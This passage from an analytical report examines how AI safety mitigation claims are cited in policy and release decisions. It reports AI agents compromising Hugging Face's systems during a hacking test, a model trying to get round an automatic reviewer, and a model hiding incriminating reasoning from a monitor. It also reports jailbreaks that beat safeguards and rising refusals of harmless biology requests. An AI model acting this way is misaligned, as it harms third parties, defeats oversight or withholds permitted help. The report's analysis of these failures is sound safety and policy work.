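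The comparisons also leave out preprints that never reached a journal, and rejecting bad papers may be the most useful thing reviewers do. Of the 1,399 preprints that Janda and colleagues started with, 23% were still unpublished after two years. Even if no reviewer would have accepted the conclusions of any of these, about 74% of all the preprints would have had a conclusion that survived, assuming the 96% agreement held for all the published ones. The real share is probably higher, since authors sometimes abandon sound papers. Brierley and colleagues had a much more selective sample, because journals had published only 3% to 4% of the preprints by the study's cut-off date.

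AI papers might change more or less than medical ones before publication. Brierley and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of papers on arXiv and bioRxiv, a biology server, which found that the text changed very little. But that comparison measured wording, and moving one decimal point can change a paper's conclusion while leaving the text almost identical.

Reviewers of AI papers may also be particularly likely to miss overstated mitigation results, because they can't easily run stronger attacks than those in the paper. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that fast publishing and weak standards for reproducing results together make it harder for policymakers to govern AI. The medical evidence suggests that speed is the smaller problem. If every AI paper had to wait for review, most conclusions would probably stay the same, but retesting a mitigation with better attacks can overturn the paper's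 main claim.

### Citing the wrong version

People keep citing old versions of preprints after newer ones have replaced them, a problem that has little to do with the quality of peer review. Gehanno, Grosjean and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of citations of medRxiv preprints in articles published on COVID-19*, checked 205 COVID-19 research articles in four leading medical journals. Sixty of the articles cited medRxiv preprints, 182 in total, and journals had already published 51 of those preprints by the time the citing article appeared.

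In 21 of the 51 cases, the published version had different data, and in five of these it also had a different conclusion. One preprint about patients in New York City gave an odds ratio of 66.8 for hospital admission among people over 75. The published version, with over a thousand more patients, gave 37.9. The citing authors weren't necessarily careless, because medRxiv didn't link to the published version in 20 of the 51 cases, and the titles of 23 papers had changed.

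Policy reports can easily cite outdated results from mitigation papers. A report that uses the original figures for TAR, for example, is citing results for a model that its developers have since replaced. Citations to arXiv often don't say which version the writer read, so a reader can't always tell whether the figures are current.

### How much AI policy relies on preprints

Policy writers seem to cite preprints without waiting for the journal version. By October 2020, policy documents had cited nine of the 66 preprints in Oikonomidi and colleagues' sample and ten of the corresponding journal articles, although the articles had been out for less time.

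*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by Suh and Byrne that citation of preprints in "AI policy documents" rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. This almost certainly doesn't mean that 40% of the sources in government documents were preprints.

*The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025), a companion study, explains its method in detail. The researchers searched Web of Science, an index of academic publications, for papers matching the words "AI" and "policy", and calculated the share that cited at least one arXiv preprint. That share rose from 3% to 38% in the United States, from 5% to 38% in Europe and from 0% to 42% in South Korea. Pooling the three regions gives a rise from 3.7% to 38.5%, close enough to the other study's 5% and 40% that the two studies probably counted the same thing.

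If so, the figure is a share of papers, not of citations, and the two can differ widely. If every paper had 50 references, and 40% of papers cited one preprint each while the rest cited none, preprints would make up less than 1% of all references. Suh and colleagues also say they did not study official policy documents or government publications.

The study's search for "AI" and "policy" could also have picked up technical papers that have nothing to do with government, and technical papers cite many preprints. In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error, a "policy" is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. For Europe in 2024, the study's text gives a rate of 48.1%, but the counts in its table work out to 38.4%. A large rise over the decade is still clear in all three regions, although the US rate fell from 50% in 2023 to 38% in 2024.

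Tran and colleagues counted individual citations in documents written for regulators. US federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before making it final, and they also request information on subjects they might regulate. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 comments of at least two pages, submitted in response to 40 such proposals and requests about AI. They used an AI model to extract the citations, then checked whether each cited research article was a preprint or a peer-reviewed paper on the day of the comment.

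Of 4,451 citations to research articles, 1,867 (41.9%) were to preprints. The share ranged from 26% for trade associations and coalitions to 51% for civil society groups, but these differences were not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for comment length and repeated comments from the same organisations. Peer-reviewed venues later published 43.5% of the cited preprints, and that share should rise because the newest ones have had little time to be published. Tran and colleagues describe their 41.9% as nearly identical to Suh and Byrne's 40%, but the match is a coincidence if Suh and Byrne counted papers rather than citations.

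The 41.9% also comes from comments on AI regulation in general, including subjects such as copyright, so it isn't a figure for mitigation results. Research was a small part of what businesses cited. In a typical business comment, the expected number of citations to research articles was 83% lower than to websites.

Tran and colleagues found that when businesses cited their own research, 75 of the 117 citations (64.1%) were to preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities and 48.6% for civil society groups. They present this as an exploratory result, and a few companies could account for much of it, since 38 organisations of various kinds made more than half of all the self-citations in the study. Businesses' own work made up 16% of the research they cited, compared with 40% for universities.

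The preprint status of those 75 citations probably matters less than that a company was citing itself, since peer review changes so little. A company that tests its own mitigation and then recommends it to a regulator has an interest in the result whether or not a conference has accepted the paper.

### Why a citation does not show influence

Tran and colleagues measured which evidence commenters presented to regulators. They say they don't know what effect the evidence had, and they didn't examine how commenters used each source. A comment might cite a mitigation paper as proof that a risk is under control or as an example of a weak test, and either citation would add one to the count.

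Even a citation by an agency is weak evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, the binding text of the rule didn't change. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that an agency is easier to defend in court if it can show it considered every serious comment.

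The remaining third doesn't prove influence either, because an agency may cite a comment to support a change it had already decided to make. Commenters can also choose evidence to support a position they already hold. Tran and colleagues cite research on US tobacco regulation which found that opponents of the rules relied more than supporters on sources that were not peer reviewed or had conflicts of interest. They also cite a study of congressional committees and think tanks which found that only 5% of the scientific papers cited by either political side were cited by both. This low overlap is what one would expect if people often chose papers this way, though it may be partly due to chance, since a paper cited in only one document can't be cited by both sides.

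Tracking citations can also miss influence, because AI companies can lobby officials, testify to Congress and talk to journalists without citing anything. Earlier research reviewed by Tran and colleagues found that agencies respond to the content of comments, and that businesses affect final rules more than other groups do. Former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency also said in a survey that they valued comments containing data. So a mitigation result in a comment could well affect a rule. To show that it had, someone would need to find text that changed after the agency read the comment, and evidence, such as interviews or internal drafts, that the agency wouldn't have changed it anyway. Many of the proposals in Tran and colleagues' study haven't yet led to a regulation, so they have no final text to examine.

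### How a claim hardens as people repeat it

A result can also come to seem more certain on its way to a policy document, without any new evidence. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) is the classic study of this. It concerns claims about beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers believed that the protein also builds up in and damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a rare muscle disease. Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed whether the protein and related molecules were abnormally present in these patients' muscles, and mapped the 675 citations they used to support their statements.

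Ten of the cited papers had experimental data on the question. Four supported the claim, all from the same laboratory, and the other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients in total, 28 of whom had no affected muscle fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten. Two of the six critical papers came from the laboratory that had produced the supportive ones, and its researchers never cited one of the two, although they made 104 citations to other papers with data on the protein.

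Greenberg calls this citation bias, and he found several other ways the claim had grown stronger. Many authors cited review articles that had no data of their own. He also counted citation paths, which are chains in which each paper cites the next. A single review lay on 63% of the paths in the network, and four reviews by one research group lay on 95%. A reader who traced several papers back to their sources would therefore keep arriving at the same few authors.

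Some authors also misreported what a source had found. One study detected no sign of the protein in three of five patients and found it in only a few fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited the study as confirming the claim.

Other authors removed the uncertainty from claims they cited. One paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it but stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage to the fibres. Greenberg found 37 citations given for statements about this timing, and nine of them were to papers that didn't discuss timing. He found the same distortions in research proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health, where applicants sometimes used them to justify their requests for money.

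Counting citation paths exaggerates the imbalance. Greenberg counted 220,553 paths supporting the claim and 28 critical ones, but the number of paths can grow much faster than the number of citations. If 50 papers cite a review that cites four studies, those 54 citations create 200 paths from the papers to the studies. Single citations are a fairer comparison, and they are still very lopsided, with 636 supportive and 21 critical.

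To test whether the bias was enough to explain the claim's authority, Greenberg simulated a network in which every paper that cited the supportive data also cited the critical data available at the time. In the simulation, five of the six critical papers became as authoritative as the supportive ones.

Greenberg studied only one claim, which he chose himself, so we can't infer from his study how often such distortions happen. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern in the literature on removing tumours that have spread from the bowel to the lungs. Researchers mapped the citations of 51 follow-up studies and found that only two cited an article questioning whether the operation works. That case also comes from critics of the evidence, who may have been especially likely to notice bad examples.

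*MyCites* reports a more ordinary sample from ecology, a study of 306 citations in which 7.2% of the cited articles did not support the statement at all and another 11.1% could be read in more than one way. Errors can accumulate when authors rely on each other's summaries instead of going back to the original paper. If every citation had the same independent 7.2% chance of being wrong, about 31% of chains of five citations would contain at least one error.

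The 40% figure for preprints in AI policy looks like a small example, from AI, of a finding that changed when it was cited. Suh and colleagues counted academic papers and said they had not studied policy documents. If Suh and Byrne did the same, a single citation, by careful researchers writing about the quality of evidence, turned a finding about academic papers into one about policy documents.

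The invented refusal method from the previous section, which an adaptive attack still beat on 23 of 50 requests, shows how a mitigation claim could harden in the same way. The claim might go through these steps:

1. The paper's abstract states that the method cut the success rate of 500 published prompts from 40% to 3% on one small model.
2. A survey of defences lists the method as reducing jailbreak success to 3%.
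3. A think-tank report cites the survey and tells readers that developers can now stop about 97% of jailbreaks.
4. A company cites the report in a comment to a regulator, as evidence that effective safeguards already exist.

Most people would accept each writer's summary of the previous document. The summary at the second step leaves out the model and the set of prompts. No document after the paper mentions the adaptive attack, because the abstract in this version leaves it out. By the fourth step, the regulator has no number to question, and the citation leads to a report that contains no experiments.

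The muscle disease literature may be a poor guide to AI in one respect. Most authors there ignored the critical studies, though nobody had refuted them, whereas AI researchers are likely to notice when someone breaks a well-known defence. But the people who write policy reports may have read only the original paper, or a survey published before the defence failed.

Researchers could measure this directly by applying Greenberg's method to one mitigation. TAR would be a good choice, because a re-test largely contradicted its first abstract. They would collect every paper, report and public comment that mentions TAR, copy the sentence that describes it, and record whether that sentence names the attacks, the model and the re-test. Tran and colleagues have already done part of this work for public comments on AI by extracting the sentence around each citation along with the source.

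## How companies and regulators rely on mitigation claims

It is hard to show that citing a paper changed a regulation. Release decisions are easier to trace, since companies sometimes say they released a model because they judged its safeguards good enough. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking abilities it considered too dangerous to release without extra protection.

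### From a test score to a release

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. It gave Astra its first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, which means that the model can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them with nobody directing each step. The framework requires stronger safeguards before the company releases such a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show how a test score came to support the release:

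1. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59%.
2. OpenAI stated that Astra "more robustly refuses requests for disallowed cyber assistance".
3. It stated that Astra's safeguards as a whole "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release".
4. Its leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after publishing the 91.5% figure.

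The refusal rate was only part of the case for releasing Astra. The model also has classifiers that block harmful answers, monitors that can stop it when it acts without permission, and restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Several imperfect safeguards can together provide a good defence, so the 8.5% of requests that Astra didn't refuse don't show that the release was a mistake. But OpenAI didn't state what refusal rate would have been too low, so readers can tell that Astra did better than Sol but not whether it did well enough.

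Even the comparison with Sol may overstate Astra's advantage. The system card describes a static test whose prompts came from attacker models that OpenAI had told to jailbreak its earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that lower scores for those models are therefore "expected". If the 91.5% comes from similar prompts, part of the gap comes from how OpenAI chose them. Suppose two models each fail against 10% of attacks, independently of each other. If researchers keep only the attacks that beat the first model, it will refuse none of them and the second will refuse about 90%, although the two are equally robust.

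OpenAI also tested the model against adaptive attackers that changed their approach over several turns, and counted it as successful only if it resisted every attempt within a given budget. Astra improved on earlier models in this test too, and that result is better evidence than the static test result.

The release also depended on Astra being less likely to cause harm on its own initiative. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, and Astra got about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. A judge assigned these flags by reading the model's written reasoning, but the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. If the judge caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 38% of Astra's, Astra would get about 53% fewer flags while misbehaving just as often.

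Some of the improvement is probably real. In a test of the models' behaviour, Sol tried to get round an automatic reviewer in 5% of runs and Astra never tried. The size of the safety improvement in ordinary use is much less certain. OpenAI's launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), called Astra "better aligned" without mentioning in that passage that the model might recognise tests. OpenAI added this caveat to the system card's summary after the release, when it expanded the card's discussion of limitations on September 9.

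### Are the most important claims the hardest to check?

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most consequential AI safety claims are often the least reproducible, a pattern they call an "evidential inversion". They divide these claims into five types, and Astra's documents contain an example of each:

| Type of claim | Example from Astra | What an outsider could check | What an outsider could not check |
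|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | Astra refuses most prompts in a fixed set of jailbreaks | How OpenAI generated the prompts | The prompts themselves |
| Alignment reduction (training reduces a bad behaviour) | About 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour | The number of tasks and the general method | The tasks, which came from internal work |
| Red-team summary | Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria | An outline of the criteria and of the firms' access | The firms' names and the attempts that fell short |
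| Controllability | Astra never tried to bypass the automatic reviewer | The design of the test | The test tasks |
| Overall risk summary | The safeguards are sufficient for release | A public summary of the internal Safeguards Report | The full report that leadership used |

The diagnosis fits Astra fairly well. Outsiders can check at least some claims about its hacking ability against another organisation's account. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, gives the same result as the system card: Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Outsiders have no similar way to check OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards were sufficient, although the release depended on it.

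The result from the four outside firms is also hard to interpret. They found no jailbreak that met the criteria, but OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added mitigations against them. OpenAI's internal testers could see the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies. The outside firms may have failed because the defences were good, because OpenAI had already fixed the worst problems, or because they had less information than the internal testers.

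Vishwarupe and colleagues' argument has limits. Their ratings of reproducibility, which run from "high" for standard image tests to "near zero" for conclusions about systemic risk, are their own assessments, not a count of coded documents. Conclusions about systemic risk also can't be reproduced the way a test can, because deciding that a risk is acceptable is a judgement. Outsiders could still check the reasoning if they had the report.

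Outside organisations supplied figures for some of Astra's safeguards, and these were less favourable than OpenAI's own. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. OpenAI's biology tests gave the model safety scores of 0.998 for severe requests and 0.970 for dual-use ones, which have both harmful and legitimate uses. Both sets of figures can be correct, because SecureBio used different requests and may have wanted refusals that OpenAI's policy doesn't require.

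SecureBio also found that Astra accepted 95.3% of harmless biology requests, compared with 99% for Sol. Yet in its launch summary, OpenAI claimed a "Pareto improvement", meaning safer answers to harmful requests without more refusals of harmless ones. The company based this claim on a broader set of tests, but it doesn't hold for biology, where OpenAI's results also show a slight increase in needless refusals.

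Prompt injection results showed a similar gap. OpenAI's internal test found that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for Sol. The tests used different attacks and counted attempts differently.

Disclosure is generally poor across the industry. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave developers an average of 40 out of 100. The index awards a point for each of 100 kinds of information that a developer discloses. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, got no points for basic information about their models. The score covers much more than safety. It also measures whether a company publishes information, not whether its safeguards work, so a company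 could earn points by fully disclosing a badly designed test.

### What companies count as adequate

Companies usually use their own published safety frameworks to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They rated each criterion from 0% to 100%, then averaged the ratings, weighting each criterion by how important they judged it to be. One researcher scored each part first, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

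The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that adopted the best existing policy on every criterion would have scored 54%.

These scores measure written commitments, so a company with good private practices and a short framework would score badly. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of criteria. Meta scored 21% here, slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but another assessment that considered more than frameworks gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, which came third. They disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score. Anthropic has replaced the policy they assessed, so its score is out of date.

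No company specified a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. This is the most relevant finding for mitigation claims, and it doesn't depend on the weights. Without a measurable standard, a company can see almost any result and then decide it is good enough. Stelling and colleagues also found that OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to consider competitors' practices when deciding what was adequate. If one company lowered its standards, others could have cited this as a reason to lower theirs.

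A numerical standard would also have to specify the attacker, the number of attempts and the judge. Otherwise, a company could meet a 1% limit by testing only old jailbreaks. Companies may reasonably hesitate to commit to these details while attacks are changing quickly, but they could still set the standard for each model before running its final tests.

### Rules about evidence and rules about disclosure

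A disclosure rule requires a company to publish what it did, while an evidence rule also sets a standard for the results and lets someone reject any that fall short. Suppose a company tests its safeguards only against 500 old jailbreaks and describes this accurately. It has satisfied the disclosure rule, but a regulator could demand an adaptive test under an evidence rule.

California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. According to Stelling and colleagues, it requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including when they use models internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law as passed in 2025 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.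 It makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably protect many honest overstatements.

Fining companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. A promise that a company "may consider" further safeguards is much harder to break than a commitment to keep jailbreak success below 1%. Stelling and colleagues found such discretionary language in most of the frameworks.

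The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Article 55 requires developers of models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them using "standardised protocols" that reflect the state of the art. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. The Code also calls for a report on each model explaining why the developer considers its risks acceptable, so the regulator can question that reasoning.

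In practice, this standard is only as demanding as the available protocols. Vishwarupe and colleagues quote the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that outside assessments "remain limited and non-standardised". A regulator can't easily reject a weak jailbreak test for departing from a standard protocol if the field hasn't agreed on one.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that requiring strong evidence of harm before regulating AI can prevent regulators from ever getting that evidence, because companies disclose selectively. For example, Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Disclosure rules are therefore useful even when they set no safety standard. Requiring a company to show that its safeguards work also avoids the problem, since the company already holds the relevant information.

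### Why companies withhold details

Companies have good reasons to keep some details private. OpenAI says its internal Safeguards Report contains information that could help attackers. It also showed its detailed scenarios for biological attacks only to selected outsiders. Publishing a set of jailbreak prompts would give attackers ideas and make the set less useful for later tests, because the prompts could end up in models' training data.

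In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential. But they think outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work, and they recommend giving independent auditors secure access.

The argument for speed is that a slow review could be out of date before anyone reads it. Brundage and colleagues point out that changes to a model or the software around it can make an accurate assessment misleading within days or weeks. Delay can also harm safety. OpenAI wants security teams to have Astra's abilities so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

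These reasons justify withholding much less than companies usually do. An attacker gains little from learning how many prompts a test used, how often the judge was wrong or which firms did the red-teaming. For material that is dangerous, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose confidential review, and would require authors to weaken any claim that outsiders cannot examine. The argument about speed is also weaker for a company that chooses its own release date. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, but it launched Astra only two days after telling the public they were sufficient.

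### Decisions that rested on a weak safeguard

To show that an overstated mitigation result led to a bad decision, someone would need evidence that the decision-makers relied on the result, that the mitigation was weaker than they thought, and that they would have decided differently had they known. The public cases provide only part of this evidence.

The clearest example of reliance on mitigation claims is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which only a small group of trusted partners could use. Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available because it had stronger safeguards.

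Amazon researchers then found a way past those safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

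It is less clear that the safeguards were weak. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. It regards the bypass as minor because it had deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It also reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. These claims all come from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in getting the controls lifted. After the redeployment, it published a detailed list of what the classifiers were and weren't meant to prevent. The list would have been more useful at launch, when it could have helped outsiders judge whether a bypass was a serious failure.

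The timing suggests that the reported bypass prompted the government's order, but it doesn't show how officials judged the risk. It also doesn't show that the new classifier persuaded them to lift the order, since Anthropic also promised them earlier access to models and more help with testing. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That result covers one known technique, so it provides little evidence about how well the classifier would block modified versions.

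For GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, the weakness of the safeguards is clearer than how much OpenAI relied on them. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute found a single jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Digital Today reports that this took about six hours. If OpenAI learned of the jailbreak before deciding to release the model and then fixed it, the testing worked as intended. If OpenAI learned of it only after that decision, it relied on safeguards that experts could defeat in less than a day.

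The most serious harm came in 2026, when OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while taking a hacking test. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring, so its earlier precautions were evidently inadequate. But that doesn't show that a published mitigation claim had misled anyone. OpenAI believes, based on later testing, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. Outsiders would need the details of that testing to check this claim too.

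## How often published errors are corrected, and who notices

After a wrong or overstated result is published, someone else must notice the problem and report it, the authors or an editor must act, and the people who relied on the result must find out. Researchers in medicine and biology have measured each of these steps, usually in separate studies. Nobody can say what share of all published errors gets corrected, because that would take a complete list of errors, and most have probably gone unnoticed. Every correction rate is therefore a share of a narrower set, such as the errors one team reported.

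### Reporting an error to a journal

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested how journals respond to reports of factual errors. They checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015, comparing the outcomes planned in advance with those in the published report. In 58 of the trials, the investigators had made changes without telling readers, such as dropping a planned outcome or adding a new one. The team sent a short letter about each of these trials within the journal's deadline. The journals published 23 of them:

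| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published | What the journal did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 | Rejected every letter |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 | Printed them after 150 days on average |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 | Rejected every letter |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | Posted them online and printed some |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2 | Posted them as online comments and formally corrected one trial |

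Errors in the letters can't explain many of the rejections. The letters covered only whether the outcomes matched, and the team put its data online for anyone to challenge. The team knows of two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies.

Some editors disagreed with the team about what counts as an error. The *New England Journal* replied that it uses its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and *Annals* suggested that switching outcomes is acceptable if a trial's main results stay the same. *Annals* has a point, since the team didn't assess whether any of the changes affected a trial's conclusions. But all five journals had endorsed a guideline that requires authors to disclose such changes. The team counted any disclosed change as correct reporting, so a sentence or two disclosing the change would usually have been enough.

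Publishing a letter doesn't change the paper it criticizes. Journals published 40% of the letters, but Goldacre and colleagues report only one formal correction, by the *BMJ*, which amounts to fewer than 2% of the misreported trials.

Journals did more about faulty images. Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025), in *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, set out to review animal experiments on brain injury after bleeding around the brain. They became suspicious because hundreds of treatments appeared to work in animals while none worked in patients, so they checked the images instead. They found problems in 243 of 608 articles, usually an image reused to represent different experiments. By July 2025, journals had corrected 55 of the 243 articles and retracted 19, and another 12 carried a warning.

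The auditors' own reports led to most of these changes (46 corrections and 16 retractions). Without such a report, journals had corrected or retracted only 12 of the 243 articles, about 5%. Nine of the corrected articles still had problems.

These percentages are shares of the problems that auditors could detect in one suspicious-looking field, so they don't describe biology as a whole. The auditors were still posting reports in July 2025, so some journals had very little time to respond.

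Few papers receive a published critique. In *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022) looked at 330 journals in 22 fields and found that 207 accepted critiques of published papers. They sampled 2,066 articles that these journals had published in 2018. Only 39 (1.9%) had a published critique linked from their web page. The sample included sound articles, so the rate would be well below 100% even if every flawed article received a critique.

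Some journals make it hard to write a useful critique. *The Lancet* accepted letters of up to 250 words within two weeks of publication, and the *New England Journal* accepted letters of up to 175 words within three weeks. A critic who needs a month to reanalyse the data would miss both deadlines.

The 39 articles drew 58 critiques, and the authors replied to 44 of them. In 41 of the replies, they maintained that their conclusions were unchanged. Some authors were probably right, because critics make mistakes too and a fair criticism may concern a minor point. But authors defend their conclusions so consistently that a reader learns little from their doing so.

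### How long corrections take

Farrah and Rabb (2019), in *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial*, looked for published correction notices (errata) for 127 articles that a Canadian agency had used in its drug reviews. They found 26 notices covering 24 of the articles. Half of the notices appeared within 123 days of the article, but the mean was 211 days because some took much longer. The six notices about errors serious enough to affect a study's conclusions took 333 days on average, compared with 175 for the others. Six is a small number, but two earlier studies also found that serious errors took longer to correct.

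A correction notice can be easy to miss. Publishers had not corrected the online text of nine of the 24 articles, though all nine pages linked to the notice. Six of the 26 notices were missing from all four databases the researchers searched, and those six covered two of the serious errors.

These delays come only from errors that someone eventually corrected. The average excludes an error that has stood for ten years without a notice, so the typical error probably lasts much longer than these figures.

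Retractions usually take longer than errata. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) found a median of two years from publication to retraction for articles published in many fields from 1980 to 2014. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* (Shepperd and Yousefi, 2023) found a median of only 68 days for 2,816 retracted papers.

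The median is probably short because publishers have retracted conference papers in bulk, often when the review process for the whole event was suspect. Computer scientists probably don't find errors that much faster. Fake reviews were a reason for 20% of the computer science retractions and randomly generated papers for 14%, while problems with results were a reason for only 3%. In 56% of cases, the publisher gave little or no information about the reason.

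### Whether people stop citing retracted papers

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, collected 13,252 passages that cited retracted biomedical papers after the year of retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Authors acknowledge a retraction more often when it is famous. According to an earlier study that Hsiao and Schneider review, between 2011 and 2018, 72% of citations to Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism mentioned its retraction.

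Authors miss retractions partly because other copies of the paper stay in circulation. Shepperd and Yousefi found that versions of retracted computer science papers often remained available outside the publisher's site, and a retraction may not reach every copy.

Retraction can still reduce citations, even if authors who cite the paper seldom mention the retraction. In another study that Hsiao and Schneider review, 240 of 250 retracted papers had fewer citations after retraction than in an equally long period before it. Some of this drop may be due to age, because citations to most papers eventually decline.

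Zhu, Jia and Leung (2024), in *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, compared 87 retracted papers about microRNAs, small molecules that help regulate genes, with a control group of 1,620 similar unretracted papers. They conclude that retraction was not associated with fewer citations, and the two groups did have similar citation totals. But compared with the controls, the retracted papers had 38% lower odds of getting more citations after retraction than before it (odds ratio 0.62, 95% interval 0.40 to 0.96).

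Zhu and colleagues also note that citations to the retracted papers kept accumulating. A running total can't go down, so this shows only that citations didn't stop. The comparison with the controls is better evidence and suggests that retraction reduced citations somewhat. An older study, described by Shepperd and Yousefi, also found a reduction, with 82 retracted medical papers receiving about 35% fewer citations than their authors could otherwise have expected.

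Some citations of retracted papers are more harmful than others. Of 478 articles that cited the retracted microRNA papers after their retraction, only 19 noted it. Most cited the papers as background or in discussion, but 14 relied on a retracted paper for their methods, and one of those 14 also used a retracted paper's data in a new analysis.

### Wikipedia and AI training data

Many people read about research on Wikipedia, where volunteers have to notice a retraction and edit every page that cites the paper. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, found 1,181 citations of retracted papers on the English site. For 28% of them, the editor who added the citation mentioned the retraction. The other 72% needed fixing, because editors had added them either before the retraction (52%) or afterwards without a warning (20%). The median time to a fix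 was 3.68 years.

Shi and colleagues measured the delay from when a paper was both retracted and cited on the page, so the 3.68 years exclude any time before the retraction. The papers had typically taken more than five years to reach that point. Only removing the citation or adding a warning in the main text counted as a fix. RetractionBot often flags retracted papers in a page's reference list, but the researchers didn't count these flags because many readers never look there. A looser definition of a fix would give a shorter delay.

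The flags still seem to help, since editors fixed citations faster after the bot flagged them. The study was observational, though, so other differences between the pages could explain part of the gap. Editors were slower to fix citations of highly cited papers, perhaps because those papers seemed authoritative.

Developers of language models collect scientific papers in bulk, including some that have since been retracted. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched peS2o, a public collection of papers used for training, for 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022 and found about 12,200 of them. For 79% of a sample of those found, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

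A model trained on a retracted paper doesn't necessarily learn anything false. In Gracia's data, 27% of retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results, while others cited problems such as plagiarism, which can occur in a paper with accurate findings. In a separate random sample of 397 retracted papers, Gracia found that 53% had at least one citation a year or more after retraction. The median paper had one such citation, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210 total.

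A clear label might help models use the right version. Gracia tested this with 59 corrections to European Union laws, not with retracted papers. When five models saw the original and corrected passages side by side without labels, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, close to chance. With dates and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time.

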